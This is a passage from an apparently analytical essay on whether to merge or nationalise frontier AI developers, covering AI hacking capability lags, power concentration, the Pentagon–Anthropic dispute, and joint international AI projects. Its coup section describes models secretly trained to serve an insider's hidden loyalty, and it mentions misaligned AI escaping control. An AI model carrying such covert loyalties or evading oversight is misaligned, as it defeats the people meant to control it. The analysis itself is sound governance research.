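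Such a head start is easier to preserve with fewer developers, because it ends when any one of them gives everyone the same capability. GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer can therefore build a dangerous model unintentionally and release it without noticing the danger. As with the unilateralist's curse, a merger would help within one country, but so would a common rule on release.

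Defenders outside the group that gets the capability first may be worse off in the meantime. In May, Anthropic knew of nearly a thousand confirmed serious flaws that nobody had yet patched, some of them probably in software that Chinese banks and ministries use. Beijing could not check whether any of this information reached American intelligence agencies, but because a private company held the list, it could at least hope that the agencies didn't have it. If a national programme ran the search, the government would have the list from the start, and Beijing would see the project as a store of weapons even if Washington called it defensive.

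Anthropic says the industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner. A national programme that followed this convention would give Beijing some reassurance, but would not prove that it had reported every flaw it found.

A country without the best American model could still find many of its own flaws with an older or open-weight one. The UK government found that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at searching code if people organised the work properly. When AISI searched its own systems with several models, every model found something worth patching. Such a country would still be exposed to the flaws that only the best model could find, which are also the most useful to an attacker.

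### How long the head start lasts

Pilz and colleagues explain why a developer can stay ahead even as its capabilities spread. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of any given quality, so more people can afford one (the access effect). The same improvements let the biggest spenders train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow.

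Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company claimed it could match the model for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. A few large companies could afford $1 billion, many governments could afford $100 million, and a criminal organisation could perhaps afford $10 million.

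Publishing a model's weights lets others get its capabilities much sooner, because they don't have to pay for the training. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or make them keep its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months, which is at the short end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

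Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out soon afterwards. CAISI and AISI tested it together on The Last Ones, with these results alongside earlier ones:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (closed) | April, restricted | 22 | 3 of 10 |
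| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models tested by then (closed) | Various | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

On average, Kimi K3 got about as far as a closed model released five months earlier. But it completed the whole attack once, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. That single success may matter more than the average, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model has a 10% chance of getting into each of 20 similar companies, the chance that it gets into at least one is 88%. Attempts are also cheap, with AISI estimating that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46.

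Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploiting browser flaws. When the testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best models were able to run code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. How long a head start lasts therefore depends on the kind of attack, and it is probably shorter for attacks on a badly run company network than on a widely used browser.

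A lag of a few months is close to the time defenders need. If developers take 90 days to patch a flaw and users take another 45 to install the patch, the flaw is open for about four and a half months. An open-weight model that could find the flaw would arrive about two weeks before users had installed the patch if the lag were four months, but well afterwards if it were seven. Organisations that rarely update their software would be vulnerable either way.

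Pilz and colleagues say that how well the leaders can defend depends partly on this gap and partly on whether the technology favours attack. The leaders can also run far more copies of their models than most attackers, which helps them search large amounts of code. In biology, a lead of four to seven months might be too short to make a vaccine. Removing dangerous material from an open-weight biology model's training data may not help for long either. In October, AISI found that this worked for protein models, but not necessarily once somebody trained the model further.

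An American merger would not by itself slow the spread of these capabilities, because GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models all come from Chinese companies. It might still lengthen the lag by increasing the American lead or making American models harder to copy. A merger in China could slow the spread more, since a secret state programme might stop publishing its best models. But Beijing might prefer to keep releasing them to win influence abroad, and any Chinese firms left out of the programme could keep publishing their own.

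A cautious developer might want to use its lead to pause, but that would shorten the time the lead gives defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that the lead can narrow if the leading developers put safety before new capabilities. If open-weight models are five months behind and keep improving at the same rate, a three-month American pause would cut the lead to two months. The next dangerous capability would then reach everyone two months after the first defenders got it.

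## Who controls a single national programme

If the United States merged its AI developers, one organisation would decide who got each new capability first and who never got it. Its head would probably answer to the President. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger could also make American promises harder for other governments to believe.

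### How a merger concentrates power

Competitors are among the few with the expertise to catch a developer misusing its AI. Suppose a developer has secretly trained its model to serve its own interests, and each of three competitors has an independent 30% chance of finding out. The chance that at least one finds out is about 66%, but if all four developers merge, there are no competitors left to do so.

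A merged programme would also have less reason to sell its best models. Hadshar and Davidson argue that withholding them would weaken everyone outside the programme, since future systems could do far more for their users than today's chatbots.

AT&T's telephone monopoly held inventions back in this way. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) recounts that the company invented the answering machine but didn't release it because it feared damaging its own business. Many of its discoveries became usable products only after an antitrust settlement in 1956 forced it to license its patents. But monopoly profits had helped pay for the research, and Corrigan accepts that too much competition can also reduce innovation.

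A merger would also bring the developer closer to the President. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one President, with limited attention, so the government can work more closely with one project than with several. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, takes this worry further by examining how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

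The paper describes three main routes to power. The last column of the table is an inference about mergers, not one of the paper's findings.

| Route | How it could work | How much it depends on having one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him | Little: he could buy the systems from several firms, if they agreed |
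| Secret loyalty | Someone inside a developer trains models to serve them covertly, and the state later puts those models in charge of weapons or offices | A lot: one hidden loyalty could spread to every system |
| Exclusive access | A small group keeps for itself AI that far exceeds everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy | Most of all: nobody else in the country has anything comparable |

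Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. A country with only one developer would have to buy from abroad to follow this last recommendation.

These arguments concern future AI systems. Nobody has staged such a coup, and today's AI could not replace an army. Exclusive access could also arise without a merger, if one private company pulled so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Its chief executive, whom voters would have had no say in choosing, would then have much the same opportunity as the head of a national programme.

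### The case for public control

Advocates of nationalisation such as Ackerman start from a concern about the power of technology oligarchs, which Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* calls the concentration of power, wealth and control among these oligarchs the most urgent risk from AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Schneier and his co-author disagreed with that solution. In August, however, their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) made a conditional case for going further. They argue that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI more responsibly than large corporations would, then gave in to the same market incentives. They think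 publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of profits.

In June, President Trump spoke favourably of the government taking smaller stakes in AI companies, while David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. One objection, made in Fortune (2026), is that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout. Sam Altman said nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported.

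None of these stakes would merge the companies, but a government that owned half of several competitors would lose money whenever they undercut each other, so it would have a reason to make them cooperate. Kalash also argues that a state can't credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He would put any stake in a separate public fund, cap or suspend its voting rights and give the government no power over what the models produce. That would protect the companies from political control but leave their chief executives in charge, which was the nationalisers' original complaint.

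Adam Thierer rejects every version in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, which would reduce innovation and freedom of speech. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations. His argument is stronger against a programme that officials run than against a passive 5% stake, though he opposes both because he thinks they share a premise.

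Corrigan adds a security argument for competition. If a few developers all build nearly identical systems, they share the same weaknesses, and a foreign rival with a different approach can surprise them. He thinks American firms were already too alike when DeepSeek produced its cheaper models. Having several firms therefore doesn't guarantee variety, but merging them would make it harder to achieve.

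The best case for a public programme is that a legislature could make it accountable in ways that no private company is. Congress could control its budget, question its staff under oath and split authority over it between several bodies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the programme's models and compete to sell them, and forbidding the programme to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. A narrower version would only do safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private firms.

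### Would the checks hold?

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a national programme from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful, and they have not seen a plan that they consider nearly robust enough. A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals, whereas a national programme that stopped selling them would only be departing from a policy, which the government could change.

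Most checks on a national programme rely on somebody obeying them. Congress can cut the programme's budget, but the programme might manage without the money if it earned billions from selling AI. A court can order the programme to stop an illegal project, but staff have to carry out the order. If AI did most of the work, there would be fewer staff to refuse an illegal instruction or tell a journalist about it.

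Dividing authority helps only if the people who share it decide independently. Suppose five officials must all approve any use of the programme's most dangerous capabilities, and each has a 30% chance of approving an abuse. The chance that all five approve is about 0.2% if they decide independently, but 30% if they all follow the President who appointed them.

Universities, companies and state governments would probably keep their copies of the models even after any rules about sharing ended. But those copies would become outdated, and if AI were improving quickly, the programme could regain exclusive access to the most advanced models within months by withholding the next one. The checks on the programme would therefore be most reliable early on, when it had the least power.

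Someone who thought AI was very likely to escape human control might still accept this greater danger of dictatorship in return for a slower, more careful programme. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with harmful goals of its own) below 10% and doubt that a merger would reduce it much, though they admit they have not modelled the trade-off.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

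The American government can put heavy pressure on a developer without owning it. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers to direct private industry.

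He and President Trump then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

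In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation the department had made under a procurement law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised, and that the company's good motives made no difference. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

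Each side has a serious argument about control. Thayer (2026) argues in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view, elected governments should decide how to fight, within the law. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. They also warned that developers would stop building in safeguards if the department could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked.

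On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

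The government has excluded Anthropic but has not made it remove the restrictions. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report.

Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on the military, which could look for another supplier. If each of four developers had an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, all four would refuse only 6% of the time. A private monopoly with the same chance of refusing would block that use 50% of the time. Having fewer private developers could therefore restrain the military more, though voters would have no control over whoever refused. Under a government programme, the objection would have to come from an employee, whom the government could replace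 without going to court.

Courts may also give the government more freedom in wartime. The D.C. Circuit had earlier refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the problem of having judges manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts could show similar deference to a national programme that began in response to a foreign threat.

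### Domestic checks and foreign trust

Governments with strong domestic checks may make more believable promises. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who make a public threat and then back down are punished politically at home. A leader who expects harsher punishment has more reason to follow through, so rivals can learn more from what he says. Fearon thought this would soften the security dilemma between democracies. By the same reasoning, Beijing could put more trust in an American promise to pause AI development if Congress and the voters would punish a President who broke it.

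Economic history offers some support. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that lenders trusted the English government more after Parliament gained control of its finances in 1688. The government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. But much of the money paid for a war against France, so the checks that reassured lenders also made England more dangerous to France.

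Later research gives the theory less support. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that many crises in the standard data contained no real threat to back down from. After correcting for this, they found that democracies' threats worked no better than other countries'. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks found that many autocracies can signal as credibly as democracies because powerful insiders can punish the leader, though regimes dominated by one person are among the exceptions. Whether insiders can restrain the leader is also relevant to a national AI programme, which might leave elections in place but weaken the officials, companies and generals who could otherwise say no to the President.

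Evidence about whether states keep promises is more relevant here than evidence about threats. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader with a different base of support took power, while changes of leader in democracies had little such effect. But allies can usually see whether a country has honoured an alliance. A secret programme could break a promise to pause without other states or Congress finding out, in which case Congress could not punish the breach.

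A rival also has to consider what an American leader might do with a superior AI if nobody at home could stop him. Suppose Chinese officials trust the current President but see a 10% chance that a successor will want to use the programme to coerce China. If Congress, the courts or the programme's own staff would block such a President four times out of five, the chance of coercion falls to 2%. If a merger removed those obstacles, the chance would return to 10% without any change in what Americans wanted.

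But domestic checks don't always favour restraint. A congressional advisory commission has urged a race to AGI, and if Congress agreed, it could block a President who wanted to pause. Beijing would then have more to fear than if the President could act alone.

A government with few checks can also reach an agreement more easily. American treaties need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which never voted on the SALT II arms treaty that President Carter signed in 1979. President Obama avoided that vote when he made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and President Trump left the deal three years later. Presidents can also leave treaties that the Senate has approved, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. A President who controlled all frontier development could order a pause in a day, without a new law or the consent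 of four companies.

A President who can act without Congress may find a pause agreement easier to make but also easier to abandon. In an invented example, such a President has an 80% chance of concluding an agreement and then a 15% chance each year of abandoning it. For a President who needs Congress, the chances are 40% and 5%. For about the first six years, a pause is more likely to be in force under the President who can act alone, and it may not need to last longer than that.

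However, China also has to agree, and in the harsher version of the Stag Hunt it would have to be about 89% sure that the United States would keep its word. The unchecked President is only 85% likely to keep his word for the first year, so China would refuse him. It would accept the checked President, who is 95% likely to keep his. If China expected to lose little from being cheated, it could accept either promise, and the President who found it easier to sign would have the advantage.

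The unwritten understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November needed only a meeting between two leaders. Chinese officials might also notice that the Defense Department had spent the year punishing a company that refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. The department could reply that it wanted to decide such matters itself, but Beijing would then have to rely on the department's word.

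The US Congress could let the President pause the national programme on his own authority but require congressional approval before work resumed. The President could then agree with China to pause quickly, but would find the agreement harder to abandon. Beijing would still need some way to check that the work had stopped.

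## Fewer states with frontier AI, and joint international projects

A merger between AI developers in the United States would leave the country's rivalry with China largely unchanged. Some proposals would instead change how many states have frontier AI, either by preventing other countries from getting it or by having several governments build it together. Scholars have debated since the 1960s whether the world is safer with fewer great powers, and some of their reasoning about armies and nuclear weapons also applies to AI.

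### Two powers, several or one

Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two dominant powers is more stable than one with several. In his account, each power knows who its main rival is and responds early to that rival's small gains. Neither depends heavily on its allies, so losing one would not be a disaster.

Karl Deutsch and David Singer took the opposite view the same year, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. A state with several possible opponents can give less attention to each, and it need not assume that another state's new weapons are all meant for it. They thought a conflict had to take up some minimum share of a government's attention before it could become a war.

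Among N states there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could fight, which makes one pair among two states and ten among five. But each of the five divides its attention among four others. A small calculation shows how much depends on what that does to the danger. Set the danger of war between two states that have only each other to watch at 1:

| Danger within each pair | Total for 2 states | For 3 states | For 5 states |
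|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same however little attention the pair gets | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Falls in proportion to attention | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Falls with the square of attention | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Deutsch and Singer's case against Waltz depends on attention mattering a great deal, and nobody has measured how much it matters. AI might also weaken their case, because a government with thousands of AI analysts could watch four rivals as closely as one. Deutsch and Singer also welcomed a world of several powers mainly as a way to buy time, and only if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

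With a single great power there are no such pairs, but Nuno Monteiro argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that this doesn't bring peace. Weak states that quarrel with the dominant power have no other great power to protect them, so they have strong reasons to seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant power has strong reasons to attack before they succeed. In an earlier article, he found that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. If only one state had frontier AI, the others would be in a similar position, with no other frontier AI power to protect them.

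History can't settle the dispute, because there has been only one period with two superpowers and one with a single superpower. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for about 45 years, but they had nuclear weapons for most of that time, and they may have been lucky. Even with a 3% chance of war each year, they would have had about a one in four chance of avoiding war for 45 years. Europe's several great powers kept a long peace after 1815 but later fought two world wars. It is therefore unclear how much the number of powers affected whether they went to war.

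The number of great powers may also differ from the number of states with frontier AI. Russia and France would still have nuclear weapons even if only the United States had superintelligence, and on Fearon's view of deterrence, that would make them very hard to conquer.

### States without frontier AI

Jervis expected small states to fear each other more than large states would, because a large state is harder to destroy. He made an exception for a state that is safe because it is much stronger than the rest. Its security gives it "a base from which it can exploit others", and the others arm in response. In the arrangement he thought best, a state would lose little if others cheated it but a lot if cooperation broke down, which would give its partners leverage over its behaviour.

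*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It argues that countries that can't build frontier AI will fall behind economically and militarily unless they buy American or Chinese systems, which would leave them dependent on suppliers that can withhold the best models, copy their data or raise the price.

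In June 2026, America's allies found out how quickly a supplier could cut them off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was ordered to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Because Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, as Brookings notes, it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

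Washington doesn't seem to have been trying to pressure its allies. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the order a kneejerk response with the only tool available, and thinks Europe's fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, agrees about the motive but finds it more worrying, because it means allies can lose frontier AI as a side effect of American domestic policy. The United States acted for its own security, and friendly countries felt less secure as a result.

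The damage would have been greater if the American laboratories had already merged. Customers lost two Anthropic models, but they could still use the company's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If one national programme had been the only American supplier, the same order could have left them with only older models and Chinese ones.

Jervis pointed out that a country that isn't self-sufficient may try to control the source of its supplies even if it has no wish to expand. He used this to help explain Japan's drive into China and South-East Asia before the Second World War. He added that the motive would disappear if some international authority could guarantee access. The EU, which joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance on AI supply chains in late June, has asked for something similar. Reiners reports that the EU's senior digital official wanted guaranteed access to American chips and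 models more than anything else, but didn't get even an informal promise.

### Will the excluded build their own?

Efforts to limit the number of states with frontier AI could increase it if fear of dependence leads other countries to start their own frontier programmes. Chatham House, the British think tank, argues that this fear and rising defence budgets could produce an AI industry with more centres of power and less contact between them, though it calls this forecast speculative.

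Governments have started to talk this way. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada would not wait for people it didn't know or trust to decide the future of AI, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. On 3 December the leaders of France and the Netherlands presented a pledge by eight European companies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French developer Mistral, to work together on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that another 80 companies offered projects worth a little over €3 billion.

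These sums are far too small to reach the frontier. According to a podcast write-up by Reed, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. By comparison, Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the likeliest founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Washington could also draw members away one at a time by offering data centres and exemptions from export controls. Leicht says readers may take his essay as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work.

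European researchers disagree about how to respond to the cut-off. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wants a joint effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus, and Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who says Europe can't develop models to compete with Fable 5 and should secure access by contract. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most European companies still put performance ahead of independence and rely on American suppliers. So the cut-off gave allies a reason to build frontier AI, but it hasn't yet produced a new developer able to do so.

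Countries without frontier AI have some leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes much of the equipment in chip factories. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* proposes pooling these assets in a coalition that bargains for access while Europe also supports its own laboratories. In Jervis's terms, the coalition would give the United States more to lose if cooperation failed. Leicht has argued for several import deals backed up by less advanced domestic models.

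A bargain of this kind would reassure allies without adding another frontier state, but only if they believed it would be kept. Leicht doubts that any deal or economic interest binds the present administration. An ally that shares his doubt has to either pursue an expensive project that may fail or rely on a promise that may not last.

Middle powers have so far cooperated mostly on safety rules. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that twenty countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. In November several of them signed a voluntary declaration in Paris with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

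### Four designs for a joint project

Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers" to pool their resources. These are countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to reach the frontier alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the example of Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns that model into a draft treaty, which its author describes as a tentative work in progress. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing a body that would be the only one in the world able to develop advanced AI.

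| Proposal | Who is in | Who controls it | What happens to outsiders | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers | Member states, with independent managers | Some could become research partners | Outside, like the United States |
| Forethought, 2025 | A few American allies at first | Weighted votes, with the United States dominant | They could join later, with less access to the technology | A possible later member |
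| Forethought, 2026 | The United States and eight allies as founders | The United States has 52% of votes | Benefits if they stop frontier training; no AI-related trade if they don't | Welcome to join, but not as a founder |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | States that sign | Its members collectively | Signatories enforce a ban on advanced AI elsewhere | A worldwide ban would need it |

If the bridge powers' project succeeded, it would add a third centre of frontier AI and raise the number of rival pairs from one to three, though its members would have less to fear from both the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues also expect that members with different interests would struggle to agree on withholding the technology from everyone else.

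The project's success is far from certain. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and a leading computing cluster about $21 billion, though they warn that these figures are unreliable. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who have moved to American companies and might not want to move back. The project would also run on chips that American companies sell, so the US government could delay it with the export controls it used in June.

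Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent, though more for relations between allies than between rivals. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so at least some European members had to agree. The organisation was running a worldwide service within five years. A later agreement capped the American share at 40%.

The Soviet Union launched a network to compete with Intelsat in 1971, but it stayed small. Forethought explains that most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the country had little need for an international system. Armed forces also had their own satellites. The Soviet Union could therefore stay out of Intelsat without risking its survival, but China could hardly feel as safe staying out of a project to build superintelligence. Intelsat's members set up domestic and regional systems once they had the technology,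 so even among allies its near-monopoly lasted only about a decade.

### What China would be joining

The 2026 draft gives enough detail about votes to work out what Beijing would get. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that had agreed to stop frontier training would share 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to new members. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

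If China bought the entire 23% and every country with a share of the 10% voted with it, they would together have 33%, just too little to stop a two-thirds majority. China would have given up its own frontier development and still be unable to block anything the founders agreed on.

America's allies would have a better deal, but less of a check on the United States than it appears from the figures. Companies can buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 67.5% of the remaining votes, and only the rule that six of the nine founders must agree would restrain it.

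The draft has other protections against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model if this proved technically feasible. But if any of the nine founders could use a kill switch alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, the project would have a 17% chance of a needless shutdown every year. Requiring several founders to act together would prevent most of these shutdowns but make it easier for the United States to block a justified one.

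For Beijing, all these protections concern a dispute among its rivals, and a longer lead for the project would look like a longer American lead backed by more countries. Forethought accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. To reduce that danger, it proposes offering outsiders cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. But a country that continued its own frontier training would lose all AI-related trade, and its government might react as Japan did in Jervis's example, when it lost supplies it thought it needed.

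If China were an equal member, the rivalry would continue inside the project. Each government would worry that the other might learn all it could, then leave and race alone. If the project's data centres were distributed as computing power is today, a breakup would leave the United States with five times as much computing power as China. Dividing it equally would remove this fear for China, but the United States would have to give up its advantage before it knew whether China meant to stay.

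### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar problem in 1946, when only the United States had the atom bomb. Officials and scientists working under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread the plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would alert the others, which would still have plants on their own territory.

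The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators, with no country able to veto them. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before controls were in place. In July, while the talks went on, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

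Each government's proposal exposed the other to what Jervis considers the worst outcome, cooperating while the other side defects. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and a body full of American allies would have judged whether the Soviets were cheating. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check that the Soviet Union wasn't secretly building a bomb.

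A better timetable might not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb, and his spies had already supplied much of the American design. He may never have intended to accept any version of the plan. Its failure is therefore evidence that a state that is behind will reject a plan that keeps it behind. It is weaker evidence that no fair plan could succeed. The 2026 draft treaty has the same weakness, because China would stop frontier training while a project with an American majority continued.

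In some ways, AI would be harder to put under international control than nuclear power. Nuclear power had no customers in 1946, so governments could have handed it to an international authority without closing a profitable industry. Companies now earn tens of billions of dollars from frontier AI. Spreading facilities among many countries would also do less good for AI, because a country that left the project might copy a model in a few hours, which it couldn't do with a uranium plant.

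Other differences between AI and the bomb make international control easier. Uranium turned out to be common, whereas advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories that depend on ASML's machines. An authority that controlled the supply of chips would, for now, have a stronger hold on AI than Baruch's proposed authority would have had on the bomb. Governments in 1946 also had little reason to fear that their own bombs would escape control. The US and Chinese governments may come to fear this about superintelligence, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that fear can make a mutual pause stable.

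The timing is different too. Baruch was bargaining over a weapon that one side had already used and the other was determined to get. Nobody has built superintelligence, so an agreement reached now would not require either government to surrender it. The United States would still have to give up its chance of building it first, and the more certain it became of succeeding, the less it would want to share.
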